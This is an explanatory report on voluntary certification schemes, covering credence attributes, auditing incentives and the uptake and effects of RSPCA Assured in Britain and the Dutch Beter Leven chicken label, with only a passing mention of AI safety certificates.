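# Voluntary ethical and welfare certification: how far it spreads, what it changes, and what it suggests for AI safety certificates

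## What a voluntary certificate is and how it could change an industry

Voluntary certification lets producers show buyers that they meet a standard higher than the law requires. An egg farm may promise to keep its hens out of cages, or a timber company may promise to spare old forest. An outside examiner checks the promise against a written standard, and the producer earns a mark for the package or a report to show to customers. The standard, the check and the mark make up a certification scheme. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many such standards but does not certify anyone itself. Its *Conformity assessment* defines certification similarly, as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

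Voluntary certification schemes are common. Deconinck and Hobeika's review for the OECD, *Understanding the Impact of Consumer-Oriented Assurance Schemes* (2023), counted 262 in the 2019 edition of one international database, 170 of them for food and farming. More than 100 schemes in Europe offer information about animal welfare, according to *Labelling and certification in practice* (Niemi, Kilpeläinen and colleagues, 2025). The usual complaint, that such schemes win a niche of willing buyers and leave ordinary practice alone, fits some better than others. Organic food's market share remains low even though almost everyone knows the label, but the Dutch animal welfare label Beter Leven covers a substantial share of the chicken, pork and eggs in Dutch shops. Whether certificates can change ordinary practice also matters for AI in 2026, as companies that build AI models take up certificates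 and safety commitments of their own.

### Why buyers need a mark

A shopper who cares about hens cannot tell a cage-free egg from any other, either on the shelf or at breakfast. Economists call a quality like being cage-free a credence attribute, a term that goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The colour of the shell is a search attribute, which the buyer can check before paying, and the taste is an experience attribute, which the buyer learns by eating. Markets supply both fairly well because a seller who disappoints buyers loses the next sale, but buyers never find out whether a product had the credence attribute they wanted.

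Some invented prices show where that leads. Suppose a caged egg costs 10 pence to produce and a cage-free egg 14, and shoppers would pay 12 pence for the first and 18 for the second. A farmer with cages who prints "cage-free" on the box earns 8 pence an egg, twice what the honest farmer earns, so other farmers have a reason to do the same. Shoppers hear about the cheating and trust the label less. If they think half the boxes are truthful, they will pay 15 pence, and the honest farmer still earns a penny an egg. Once they think fewer than a third are truthful, they will pay less than 14, and the honest farmer loses money on every egg. Cage-free farming then disappears, even though shoppers would have paid enough to cover its cost if they could trust the label. Deconinck and Hobeika describe the same process for food claims in general. They add that laws against false claims only partly prevent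 it, since people can reasonably disagree about what "fair" or "sustainable" means.

*Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods* (Sheldon, 2016) gives a formal model. Firms pay a fixed cost to enter a market, choose a quality and then compete on price. If buyers can see quality, two firms survive, one selling a better good and one a cheaper good. If buyers cannot see quality, two firms' goods would look the same, so competition would eliminate their profit and neither would recover its entry cost. Only one firm therefore enters, and it sells the low quality at a monopoly price. A trustworthy label allows a second firm to enter, which widens choice and lowers prices. This result depends on the entry cost. Without it, two firms survive with or without a label, and a label lets them stop competing directly, so poorer buyers pay more for the lower grade.

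Creane, Jeitschko and Sim point out that certification also lowers the average quality of uncertified goods, because good products leave that group. If certificates are expensive, some good producers can be forced out of the market, and buyers and sellers together may end up worse off.

Labels have a further limit, which Sheldon thinks the research on food has mostly skipped. The textbook seller of a credence good is the car mechanic, who first diagnoses the car and then repairs it. A label covers only the second step. It can assure the shopper that the hens were kept without cages, but someone else decided that cages were the thing to worry about, and the shopper is no better able to check that judgment.

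### The parts of a scheme

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets rules for forests and for the wood and paper that come from them. Its division of labour, described in FSC's *Certification system*, is a good template because a different party does each job.

The first job is writing the standard. FSC leaves this to its more than 1,200 members, who vote in three equally weighted chambers that represent environmental, social and economic interests. In other schemes a government, a charity, a trade association or a supermarket writes the rules, and whoever writes them largely decides how hard they are to meet.

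Inspection comes next. A forest owner applies to a certification body, a separate company that visits the site and, if the visit goes well, issues a certificate that lasts five years, with an audit every year. Before the certification body decides, a second expert who took no part in the audit reviews it. A separate "chain of custody" certificate covers the wood as it passes through sawmills and factories, since a well-run forest is no use to the shopper if a factory mixes its logs with others. For RSPCA Assured, the farm scheme of the British animal charity RSPCA, an assessor visits, an independent certification body studies the report, and the certificate lasts 12 months. Producers can also inspect themselves, and buyers can inspect their suppliers. Deconinck and Hobeika call these first-party and second-party checks, and reserve the word certification for a check by a third party.

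Checking the inspectors is called accreditation. A national accreditation body usually does this by confirming that the certifier works to international standards, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. Accreditation is optional in most countries, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), but many certifiers choose it to show their competence. FSC relies on a company called Assurance Services International, which examines certifiers every year and can suspend them, but cannot suspend forest owners. Since 1 January 2026, the world association above the national bodies has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced two older organisations.

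The producer normally pays the certifier. Bureau Veritas, for example, states in *FSC® certification documents and standards* that its certification arm is funded by the clients it certifies. The worry is that an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. FSC has no say in the fees, but it requires certifiers to publish their fee schedules and keep a committee to guard their impartiality.

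In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who reported on their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there and found, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that these auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a second group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, as *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) describes. Over two years, the auditors in this group reported more truthfully, far fewer plants passed falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. These audits were part of a regulatory system, whereas a firm in a voluntary scheme can also leave or move to a softer one, so its auditor probably has a stronger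 incentive to be lenient.

The last part is how the scheme treats producers who fail. RSPCA Assured's *Reviews and sanctions* describes responses that range from informal advice, through formal warnings and extra unannounced inspections at the farm's expense, to temporary or permanent withdrawal of certification. In cases of cruelty or fraud, the scheme may also pass its evidence to the authorities. Under the rules of Red Tractor (2024), another British farm scheme, a suspended farm may not sell its goods as assured, and it loses its certificate if it has not corrected the faults within three months. Either way, it can usually go on selling to buyers who do not ask for the mark, so the main punishment is losing whatever the mark was worth to the farm.

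Schemes also differ in their number of grades, which affects what they can change. Some offer a single mark, which a product either has or lacks. Others use a tiered label, such as one, two or three stars, so that a producer can start low and move up. A single high standard keeps most producers out, while a low first star lets many in but requires less of them.

The second difference is what the examiner looks at. A product certificate concerns the product or how the producer made it, such as whether eggs came from cage-free hens. A management-system certificate, such as one for the environmental standard ISO 14001, concerns the company's procedures for setting goals, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. Harrison stresses in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* that such systems let each participant set its own goals. A factory can legitimately hold the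 certificate and still pollute more than a rival without one.

### Counting members and counting change

A scheme's uptake, its effect on members and its effect on non-members are easy to confuse. Uptake is the share of a market that the scheme covers. The additional effect is the change in practice, among members, non-members or both, that would not have happened without the scheme.

Imagine a region with 100 egg farms, of which 15 have no cages and 85 do. A cage-free scheme opens and 20 farms join: the 15 that already complied, and 5 that take out their cages in order to qualify. Uptake is 20 per cent of farms. A visitor who compares the two groups finds no cages on any certified farm and cages on all 80 of the others, and may conclude that certification works wonders. Only 5 farms changed anything. Economists call the reason selection, the tendency of producers who already meet a standard,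 or nearly do, to be the ones who join. (The reverse can also happen, with the least trustworthy firms the keenest to hold a mark, a charge that researchers have laid against website privacy seals.)

For the 15 farms that already complied, the scheme may still have been good business. Their eggs used to go into the same boxes as everyone else's, and now they sell at a higher price to shoppers who care how hens are kept. But the hens on these farms live as they did before. Deconinck and Hobeika say that a scheme of this sort may simply "reshuffle" existing products among buyers.

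Even 5 may be too high. If 2 of those farms were about to replace their old cages with open barns anyway, the scheme's additional effect is 3. Harrison distinguishes three measures that evaluators tend to confuse: the change since some starting year, the change compared with what would have happened without the scheme, and the change compared with what another policy would have achieved. The scheme scores 5 on the first measure and 3 on the second. It may look weak on the third, since a ban on cages would have reached all 85. Harrison complains that supporters of voluntary programmes tend to stop at the first.

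The certified share also depends on whether we count farms or hens. If the 20 certified farms keep 5,000 hens each and the other 80 keep 50,000 each, 20 per cent of farms are certified but only about 2.4 per cent of hens.

A scheme can also change farms that never join it. Suppose a supermarket takes the idea from the scheme and starts asking its suppliers about cages, and 10 of the 80 uncertified farms remove theirs as a result. The scheme has then changed 15 farms, two thirds of them non-members.

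### Four routes to the rest of the market

A scheme could move a whole industry by any of these routes:

- Shoppers pay a price premium for the marked product, and producers convert in order to earn it.
- Business buyers, such as supermarkets and restaurant chains, make the standard a condition of supply, so that producers must meet it or lose the contract.
- Investors, lenders and insurers offer better terms to firms that hold the certificate, or turn away firms that lack it.
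- Lawmakers write the scheme's standard, or something close to it, into rules that bind everyone.

Australia provides an example of two of them. *The consumer labelling turn in farmed animal welfare politics* (Parker, Carey and Scrinis, 2018) describes how the government declined to ban battery cages and left hen welfare to labels. By 2014 the two big supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths, had put all their own-brand chicken meat under the RSPCA's Australian label, and around 60 per cent of the country's chicken meat came to carry it. For free-range eggs, the chains set a limit of 10,000 hens per hectare outdoors, where the egg industry had proposed 20,000 and animal and consumer groups wanted 1,500. The government then put the supermarkets' figure into the legal definition of free range.

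This was a success in uptake, but Parker and colleagues judge it harshly because the chicken standard asked for only slightly more space and somewhat better sheds, and because the egg rule may have entrenched a cheap improvement in law. They describe a "governance gap" between what labels can achieve and what regulation would have to do. Their figures also show again that a label's share depends on what is counted. Free-range eggs made up 40 per cent of eggs sold in cartons, but about half of Australia's eggs went to caterers and food factories, and most of the country's hens were still in bare cages.

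*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) gives the fullest statement of the pessimistic view. It reviews environmental programmes that governments run and firms may join, though few do. Performance Track, for years the flagship voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which the programmes with the greatest rewards attract the fewest members, because governments attach strict entry conditions to them. Where researchers find any effect on members, it is usually small, and the better results tend to come when compulsory rules seem likely. Pessimists also argue that a voluntary programme can make a problem look solved and so reduce the pressure on legislators to act.

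This evidence is strong for the programmes it covers, whose main reward is often public praise. It is less certain to apply to a mark that a supermarket requires. Coglianese and Nash note that Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, is an exception, with some 16,000 participating businesses and a label that gives them something to sell.

Optimists expect certification to spread in stages because firms have different motives. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's RTAU, argues that leading firms may seek certification out of conviction or to stand out, that the large middle of a market responds to self-interest, and that the least engaged may need rules imposed on them. On this view, a small early membership is a first stage, and the standard that the leaders have tested is ready when big buyers or lawmakers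 want one.

They also have a technical objection to the studies. Matisoff (2015) argues that the usual statistical methods can miss benefits that spill over to non-participants, along with changes in what firms regard as normal conduct. In the invented example, 5 of the 20 members improved (a quarter), as did 10 of the 80 non-members (an eighth). Subtracting the second rate from the first gives an estimate that the scheme improved an eighth of the 20 member farms, or 2.5. The true figure is 15 if the scheme also led the 10 non-members to improve, but 2.5 is about right if they took out their cages because new barns had become cheaper. The farm counts are the same either way, so telling the two explanations apart takes evidence of why the non-members changed, such as a supply contract that names the standard. Coglianese and Nash know the spillover argument and regard such effects as weak at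 best.

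## RSPCA Assured in Britain: most laying hens, few meat chickens

RSPCA Assured certifies about 70 per cent of Britain's laying hens and about 2 per cent of its meat chickens. The same charity writes both standards and the same team of assessors checks farms against them, so the gap cannot be due to the name on the label.

The RSPCA launched the scheme in 1994 as Freedom Food, with standards for pigs and laying hens. It later added sheep, dairy cows, meat chickens, turkeys, ducks and salmon, and renamed the scheme RSPCA Assured in 2015. Membership rose from about 1,700 businesses in 2005 to 4,015 at the end of 2024, according to RSPCA Assured's *Annual review 2024*. Hauliers, slaughterhouses and packers must join as well as farms, to maintain the chain of custody. Members pay a fee that covers the cost of their inspections, and companies that print the label on food pay for a licence. The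 scheme takes no public money, according to RSPCA Assured's *Who we are*, so it depends on the farms it inspects and the brands that sell their produce. Its income in 2024 was about £6.3 million.

### Counting the animals

The figures below are for 2024, when RSPCA Assured set its own records beside official counts of animals.

| Species | Certified animals | All animals kept | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
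| Salmon (Scotland) | 30.5 million | 37.0 million | 82% |
| Laying hens | 29.5 million | 41.9 million | 70% |
| Turkeys (England) | 0.87 million | 3.1 million | 28% |
| Pigs | 1.1 million | 4.7 million | 24% |
| Meat chickens | 2.6 million | 112.4 million | 2.3% |
| Dairy cattle | 37,456 | 1.8 million | 2.0% |
| Beef cattle | 2,827 | 1.3 million | 0.2% |
| Sheep | 660 | 31.0 million | about 0% |
| All | 64.7 million | 233.3 million | 28% |

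Salmon, which the scheme included for the first time that year, account for much of the 28 per cent total. Without them, the scheme covers 34.2 million of 196.3 million land animals, or about 17 per cent. Laying hens make up about 86 per cent of those 34.2 million. Without the hens, the scheme covers 3 per cent of the remaining land animals.

These figures count animals alive at one time, which makes the scheme's coverage look larger because it is strongest in hens, and hens live for well over a year while meat chickens are slaughtered within weeks. Suppose, in round figures, that farmers replace hens every 18 months and fill each meat chicken place seven times a year. Certified farms would then take in about 20 million new hens and 18 million new meat chickens a year, out of some 815 million for all British farms. The scheme covers 21 per cent of the hens and meat chickens alive at one time,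 but less than 5 per cent of those taken in each year. Even the 2.3 per cent for meat chickens is probably a little high on the yearly measure, since certified birds grow more slowly and fewer of them pass through a shed in a year.

The scheme's growth is harder to measure because its counting method changed. It reported covering 51 per cent of hens in 2022, 64 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. Its figure for pigs went from 24 per cent to 43 per cent and back to 24 per cent over the same three years, which seems to reflect how they were counted. For 2024, the RSPCA, the scheme's parent charity, gave a total of 12 per cent in *Our impact*, while the scheme itself gave 28 per cent. The lower figure matches the 2022 total in RSPCA Assured's *Annual review 2023*, which left out salmon. Older figures are better evidence of real growth. FMCG Magazine reported that the number of certified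 land animals rose from 15.9 million in 2015 to 25.9 million in 2020.

### Why the label took over eggs

Since 2004 the law in Britain and the EU has required sellers of shell eggs to declare whether the hens were organic, free range, barn or caged, and a number stamped on the shell gives the same information. McCulloch, in *Labelling for Animal Welfare in the UK*, credits this rule with raising the cage-free share of British production from 31.6 per cent in 2003 to 55.7 per cent in 2013. The timing fits, but the same decade also brought the 2012 ban on barren battery cages and supermarkets' own decisions to drop caged eggs, and there is no unaffected market to compare with.

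Catering is the closest available comparison, because the egg-labelling rule applies only in shops. FarmingUK's *Seven in 10 Brits would avoid restaurants serving lower-welfare eggs* describes a survey, commissioned by RSPCA Assured, in which more than four in five consumers said they check egg labels when shopping, while 4 per cent said they always ask about sourcing when they eat out. Restaurants may legally use imported eggs from cages that British farmers may not use, and 72 per cent of people did not know this. Caterers also care more about price than supermarkets do, so the missing label explains only part of the difference.

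The code helps to explain why British egg producers went cage-free, but not why they joined RSPCA Assured, since eggs can be sold as free-range without a charity's mark. About 70 per cent of the country's 26 million free-range hens are in the scheme, according to Farmers Weekly's *How new RSPCA Assured layer standards affect egg producers*, so nearly 8 million are outside it.

The most likely reason most producers joined is that their customers required it. In 2012 Sainsbury's became the first retailer to put only Freedom Food eggs in its own-brand range. By January 2026 six supermarket chains, including Aldi and Morrisons, sold only cage-free shell eggs, and 83 per cent of the egg industry was cage-free. Farmfoods was the only major retailer with no stated commitment to stop selling caged eggs, according to FarmingUK's *Charities urge Farmfoods to rethink caged-egg sourcing as ban looms*.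 Most supermarkets promised cage-free eggs in general, which demands less of producers than requiring certified eggs.

Shoppers looking for the label cannot account for much of this coverage. Only 25 per cent of consumers recognised RSPCA Assured in a 2026 survey by the British Egg Industry Council, according to FarmingUK's *British Lion remains UK's most recognised food assurance mark*. The council runs the rival British Lion mark, which came first with 80 per cent, and RSPCA Assured has claimed 58 per cent from older research of its own. Even at 58 per cent, it is hard to see how shoppers' choices could have brought 70 per cent of hens into the scheme. The supermarkets' decisions are on record, but it is an inference that they caused most of the coverage. A survey asking farmers why they joined would test that inference better than the dates can.

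Similar decisions about other foods had smaller effects. McDonald's moved to certified pork in 2013, and Co-op did the same for its own-label pork in 2018, yet about three quarters of pigs remain outside the scheme. M&S stores nationwide were selling certified milk by 2017, and in 2022 M&S became the first retailer to sell only certified fresh chicken, according to RSPCA Assured's *Annual Review 2022*. A chain can bring only its own suppliers into the scheme, and M&S sells a small part of the nation's milk and chicken.

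### Why it did not take over chicken

The RSPCA's chicken standard requires slower-growing breeds, which add to a farmer's costs with every flock because the birds eat and occupy the shed for longer before they reach the same weight. An egg farmer who gives up cages rebuilds a shed once and spreads the cost over years of egg production. Louise Valducci of the charity Compassion in World Farming told The Grocer that a change of breed needs "a huge investment". The breed change is also the expensive part of the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge that campaigners ask food companies to sign.

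A comparison with Australia suggests that breed rules greatly affect how many chickens a label covers. The RSPCA's separate Australian label permits fast-growing birds, which makes it cheaper to meet than the British one, and in 2024 it covered 721 million chickens, or 97.4 per cent of those bred for meat. These figures come from RSPCA Approved's *Impact Report 2023-24* (2025), as cited in *The Royal Society for the Promotion of Cruelty to Animals* (2026), an attack on the scheme by the advocacy newsletter Herbivore Club. The breed rule may not explain the whole gap between Australia's 97.4 per cent and Britain's 2.3 per cent, because the countries differ in other ways, above all in the power of Australia's two big supermarket chains. Mark Steele resigned as vice-president of the RSPCA in New South Wales in September 2026 over the fast-growing birds.

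British chicken producers can also get certified more easily through Red Tractor, which covers over 90 per cent of meat chickens and whose standards McCulloch judges to be at or barely above the legal minimum. Fresh chicken has no equivalent of the compulsory egg code. The government developed a label graded from A to E for pork, chicken and eggs, then shelved it in July 2023. The RSPCA told Nation.Cymru (*Why cutting just a few sausages and burgers from our diet*) that standard chicken sits at eye level and dominates the shelves, while higher-welfare chicken comes in fewer pack types and is harder to compare on price. All this is plausible, but none of it measures how many more certified chickens people would buy if the shops changed.

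Two other explanations rest more on reasoning than on data. The first is the extra cost per purchase: a few pence on an egg is easier to accept than a pound or more on a whole bird. In a survey for RSPCA Assured (2025), 62 per cent of shoppers said they would rather spend more on British higher-welfare products than settle for cheaper ones. Chicken sales show that few do so when the price difference is large.

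The second is the number of producers. A handful of companies raise most Scottish salmon, so a few decisions could bring four fifths of the fish into the scheme. But a few large processors also dominate British chicken, and they have stayed out. Concentration probably lets an industry join quickly once its main companies want to, but it doesn't give them a reason to join.

### Raising the standard for hens

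High uptake gives producers a say in how far the standard can rise. In 2023 the RSPCA published new rules for laying hens that required natural daylight, as well as verandas on all barn units and on new or refurbished free-range units. Producers' groups objected at once, and Ryan (2025), in *RSPCA acts on member concerns over welfare rules*, calls the backlash "unprecedented". The RSPCA dropped the veranda rule for free-range farms and gave everyone 16 more months to comply. The National Farmers' Union welcomed these concessions in *RSPCA Assured standards for laying hens*.

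In July 2025 the scheme paused a further rule, on daylight around the popholes through which free-range hens leave the shed. It then set the rule to apply to flocks placed from 1 December 2026, although producers still feared it would stress the birds, according to FarmingUK's *RSPCA Assured sets December date for delayed pophole daylight rule* (2026). Barn houses built since October 2025 must have windows, and existing ones have until May 2032 to add them.

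A niche scheme could have let the objectors leave, but RSPCA Assured covered 70 per cent of laying hens. Their departure would have reduced its coverage and fee income, and the hens on their farms would have lost whatever the standard gave them. The RSPCA chose to raise the standard more slowly and keep more birds in the scheme. That may well be better for the hens, but it means that standards in the largest part of the scheme rise only as fast as its members will accept.

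### The 2024 exposés and the Crowe review

In June 2024 the campaign group Animal Rising published footage from 45 farms that it said were members of the scheme. The footage showed chicks dying in poultry sheds and pigs left dead for days. The barrister Ayesha Smart reviewed the material and identified 280 breaches of the law and 94 of welfare codes, according to *Ayesha Smart* (2024), a notice from her chambers, 33 Bedford Row. RSPCA Assured said breaches on its farms were "very rare", The Grocer reported.

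The scheme then sent its own assessors. Eight of the 45 farms turned out not to be members, and the campaigners had misidentified some others, which brought three more members into the inquiry. The assessors visited 40 farms and found 90 breaches of the standards at 22 of them. They saw no sign of most of what the campaigners had alleged. The scheme expelled three members and sanctioned nine. The RSPCA concluded that the findings did not reveal widespread suffering, and pointed out that each farm must meet over 500 standards. But 12 farms out of 40 is a high rate of punishment among farms that already held the certificate. Assessors who arrive after the filming also cannot check some allegations, such as whether there was a dead pig in a pen when the campaigners filmed it.

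The RSPCA also commissioned the audit firm Crowe to review the scheme. Crowe organised 225 unannounced visits to randomly chosen farms, of which 200 led to an assessment. Half of the assessed farms had no breaches, and 93 per cent had fewer than five. Most of the 294 breaches were minor or administrative, and recurring faults included missing straw bales and wet litter. Crowe's *RSPCA Assured* concludes that the scheme "is operating effectively" and makes 20 recommendations.

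Two of Crowe's comparisons count in the scheme's favour. The outside auditors found about as many breaches as RSPCA Assured's own staff, and unannounced visits turned up about as many as planned ones. If the scheme's staff had been lenient with paying members, as the auditors in Gujarat were, the outside auditors should have found more breaches than they did.

The review is weaker evidence about cruelty. Crowe did not visit the farms in the footage. Crowe's staff or an outside auditor attended only half the visits, and the visits did not cover every standard. Of the 22.5 million animals on the farms, about 18 million were fish. The scheme did not grade breaches by severity, so a missing record and an injured animal each counted as one breach. On this crude measure, the farms in the footage were somewhat worse than usual, averaging 2.25 breaches each compared with about 1.5 in Crowe's random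 sample.

Neither exercise could show what happens when no inspector is present. In November 2025 For All Animals, a coalition of 14 groups, filmed at a dairy farm near Bristol that was then in the scheme. The coalition says workers abused cows before and after a ten-minute visit by an inspector for M&S, and that one struck a calf less than a minute after the inspector left. Plant Based News, a campaigning outlet, reported the allegations in *Workers 'Hit, Drag, And Swear' At Cows On Award-Winning UK Dairy Farm*. That inspector was checking M&S's requirements, but workers can also change their behaviour as soon as an unannounced RSPCA assessor arrives.

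### Resignations and the charge of welfare washing

The musician Brian May quit as an RSPCA vice-president in September 2024, saying the charity had not acted strongly enough against members with poor practices. In October Matthew Glover, who founded Veganuary, paid for advertisements on the London Underground warning shoppers not to trust the label. In December Animal Rising released footage from four certified slaughter sites and alleged that workers at one had stunned 85 per cent of pigs incorrectly. The RSPCA's president, the broadcaster Chris Packham, resigned, as did the former Green MP Caroline Lucas, a vice-president, according to BBC News' *Packham quits RSPCA over abattoir cruelty claims*.

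RSPCA Assured suspended three slaughterhouses at once. It later expelled one for significant welfare failings and readmitted the other two, on condition of six extra unannounced visits in a year and monthly reports from their cameras. The scheme had required cameras in its members' slaughterhouses since 2011, but it learned about the worst site from activists.

Glover accused the charity of "welfare-washing", which means using a kind-sounding label to make ordinary farming look acceptable. The charge combines two arguments. The first is that the scheme deceives shoppers because it fails to enforce its own rules, which better inspections could address. The second is that a charity founded to prevent cruelty should not endorse killing animals, even under a scheme that worked perfectly.

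Packham added that the scheme was "propping up the meat industry". This is hard to believe for chicken, since sales grew strongly in 2024 while only about one bird in forty was certified. The claim is more plausible for eggs and salmon, where the label covers most of the market, but supporting it would take evidence that people would eat less of them without the label. Shoppers seem to have taken little notice of the year's scandals, as trust in the label stayed at 66 per cent throughout, according to YouGov figures in The Grocer.

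The RSPCA replied that nobody else does this work, that state inspectors carry out welfare investigations on just 3 per cent of farms, and that standards would fall without the scheme. It has since conceded part of the critics' case, accepting in its *Trustees' Annual Report and Accounts 2025* that the label "alone won't end lower-welfare farming". Its strategy now pairs the label with a campaign to cut the consumption of animal products. For All Animals wants the charity to stop certifying what the coalition calls factory farms.

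### More inspections and later targets

In October 2024 the RSPCA's chief executive told The Grocer that farm visits would rise from one a year to as many as four. The scheme has since hired more assessors and appointed managers to run investigations. The trustees report that it made 34 per cent more farm visits in 2025 than in 2024, and 30 per cent more unannounced ones. RSPCA Assured had forecast a 14 per cent rise in visits to all members. It carried out 3,965 assessments in 2024 for about 4,000 members, so a rise of 14 to 34 per cent implies 1.1 to 1.3 visits per member a year, far fewer than four.

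In October 2025 the scheme cut its 2030 target from more than half of Britain's farmed animals to 36 per cent, and moved the target of more than half to 2050. It also expected to add over 5 million animals by the end of 2025. The trustees' report, published in 2026, gives a gain of 2.3 million and total coverage of almost 28 per cent. However, a footnote dates the comparison to January 2025, so the forecast and the result may not cover the same period.

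On the 2024 counts, the scheme would need to certify about 19.3 million more animals to cover 36 per cent. Certifying every remaining laying hen and salmon would add 18.9 million, which is slightly too few. Covering half would take 52 million more, and the only large groups left are some 110 million meat chickens and 31 million sheep. The scheme now covers 660 sheep, so unless it can interest sheep farmers, the 2050 target depends on persuading the chicken industry to pay for slower-growing birds.

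## The Dutch Beter Leven label and the supermarkets that adopted it

The cost of slower-growing breeds keeps nearly all British chicken producers out of RSPCA Assured, but Beter Leven ("Better Life"), a Dutch label that also requires slower-growing breeds, covers more than half of the chicken sold in the Netherlands. The charity Dierenbescherming (the Dutch Society for the Protection of Animals) introduced the label for chicken in 2007. The label has three tiers, marked by one to three stars, and Dutch supermarkets have required at least one star for fresh chicken since early 2024.

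*Tiered certification schemes for slower-growing chicken* (Ryba, 2025) reports an industry expert's estimate that the label covers 55 to 60 per cent of the whole market. Sales figures in Pluimveeweb's *Consument koopt vaker voeding met keurmerk door flinke toename sterkip* are roughly consistent with this estimate. In 2023, 60 per cent of the chicken sold carried a label of some kind, up from 44 per cent in 2021.

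### What one star requires

A conventional meat chicken lives for five or six weeks, while a one-star chicken must live for at least eight and come from a slower-growing breed. Its shed must have daylight, eight hours of darkness, straw bales or similar material to keep the birds busy, and a covered run along the side. *Gevolgen van de omslag naar Beter Leven keurmerk 1 ster vleeskuikens* (Bos, Jebbink and van Harn, 2023) compares these rules with ordinary farming and with the supermarkets' own standards, which the one-star standard replaced.

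| | Conventional | Supermarkets' own standards | One star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at slaughter | 35–42 days | 46–53 days | at least 56 days |
| Growth per day | about 65 g | at most 45–50 g | at most 45 g |
| Birds per square metre | 18–21 | 13.5–15 | 12 |
| Covered run | not required | not required | required |
| Farm cost per kg of live bird, 2017 | 82.6 cents | 99.5 cents | 119.2 cents |

The two-star standard is stricter than the one-star standard, and three stars go to chicken that is organic or close to it. In 2018 about 95 per cent of Beter Leven chicken had a single star.

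One-star chicken cost farmers 44 per cent more to produce than conventional chicken in 2017. Half of the difference was fixed costs, because a farm that converts keeps about 40 per cent fewer birds and has to build a run. Another third was feed, because slower-growing birds eat about 2.1 kilograms for each kilogram they gain, compared with about 1.5 for conventional birds.

Shoppers paid a smaller premium. Research for the European Commission in 2021, which Ryba cites, found that one-star chicken cost €8.90 a kilogram and unlabelled chicken €7.00, a difference of 27 per cent. But by then the unlabelled fresh chicken in Dutch supermarkets also came from slower-growing birds, so the 27 per cent covers only the step from the supermarkets' own standards to one star. That step raised farm costs by 20 per cent.

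### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2012 the activist group Wakker Dier began a long campaign, aimed mainly at supermarkets, against what it called the *plofkip*, or "exploding chicken". In February 2013 producers, processors and supermarkets responded with a joint agreement called the Kip van Morgen, the Chicken of Tomorrow. From 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met a shared minimum standard: growth of at most 50 grams a day, 19 birds per square metre instead of 21, six unbroken hours of darkness and more straw. This standard fell well short of one Beter Leven star, and the parties intended it to be cheaper to meet.

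The participating chains sold about 95 per cent of the chicken Dutch households bought. When nearly all the competitors in a market agree to stop selling the cheaper product, the law treats the agreement as a cartel unless it passes four tests. It must improve production, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough competition. In January 2015 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, published an analysis concluding that the agreement failed.

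ACM valued the benefits at what shoppers would pay for them. Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability* explains the method with an example. A respondent chooses between a chicken that lived 40 days for €8 a kilogram and one that lived 45 days with more space for €10. Anyone who picks the second would pay at least €2 for the improvement. ACM estimated from many such choices that shoppers would pay 68 cents more per kilogram of fillet for the better welfare and 14 cents for the environmental measures. They would pay nothing for the health benefits, because the industry was going to meet its target for antibiotics anyway. The benefits totaled 82 cents per kilogram, less than the extra cost of €1.46.

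Peter van Horne, the economist who had calculated the €1.46, objected to how ACM used it. In *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*, on the Dutch poultry trade site Pluimveeweb, he said that the figure was the supermarkets' extra cost, which they might not pass on in full, and that it assigned the whole cost to fillet. The second point could have reversed the result, because fillet makes up about half of the fresh chicken that supermarkets sell. Spread evenly over all of it, the same sum would come to about 73 cents a kilogram, less than the 82 cents that shoppers were willing to pay. But that works only if the other cuts can also sell for more, and Dutch producers traditionally exported legs and wings to buyers who had no reason to pay for Dutch welfare rules. The European Commission (2022) lists this among the general problems of welfare schemes, whose members must sell some cuts at no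 premium alongside conventional meat.

ACM's method also valued the birds' welfare only at what shoppers would pay for it, so a large benefit to chickens would count for little if shoppers cared little about it. Even so, Wakker Dier took the analysis as support for its view that the agreement offered chickens too little.

### How the supermarkets got there separately

Albert Heijn, one of the two largest chains, introduced a slower-growing chicken of its own in 2014, and its main rival Jumbo soon followed. By 2017 all fresh chicken in Dutch supermarkets met at least the Chicken of Tomorrow standard, according to Wageningen University & Research. Most chains went further than the agreement would have required. Jumbo's chickens, for example, lived for 49 days at 13.5 birds per square metre, while the agreement would have allowed 45 days and 19 birds.

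In *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020), ACM reviewed its decision and concluded that the agreement had probably been unnecessary. In a statement, *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, its chairman gave independent labels a significant part of the credit. The evidence for that is thin, because chicken with a Beter Leven or organic label rose only from 11 per cent of supermarkets' fresh chicken in 2014 to 21 per cent in 2018, then slipped to 19 per cent in 2019. The other four fifths was raised in better conditions because of the chains' own purchasing rules.

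ACM was also judging its own ruling, and it acknowledged that it could not tell whether approval would have brought faster progress, or whether the chains had kept to the spirit of the agreement despite the ruling. The second possibility is plausible, since Albert Heijn launched its chicken while the agreement still stood.

The label became dominant only when the supermarket chains committed to it. From mid-2021, one chain after another promised that all its fresh chicken would have at least one star. Bos and colleagues attribute this partly to continued pressure from Wakker Dier. The group took out newspaper advertisements praising the chains that had committed and naming the four that had not, according to Pluimveeweb's *Weer acht supermarkten stappen over op sterrenvlees*.

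In the same article, the Dierenbescherming argued that a shared standard prevents unfair price competition. The Chicken of Tomorrow agreement was meant to do the same. With a public label, each chain could adopt the same standard as its rivals without negotiating with them, and ACM had suggested in 2020 that an independent label could replace a restrictive agreement. But the label's adoption reduced choice in much the same way ACM had objected to, and its minimum standard is stricter than the agreement's. Shoppers who want cheaper fresh chicken now have to look for it at a butcher's or a market stall.

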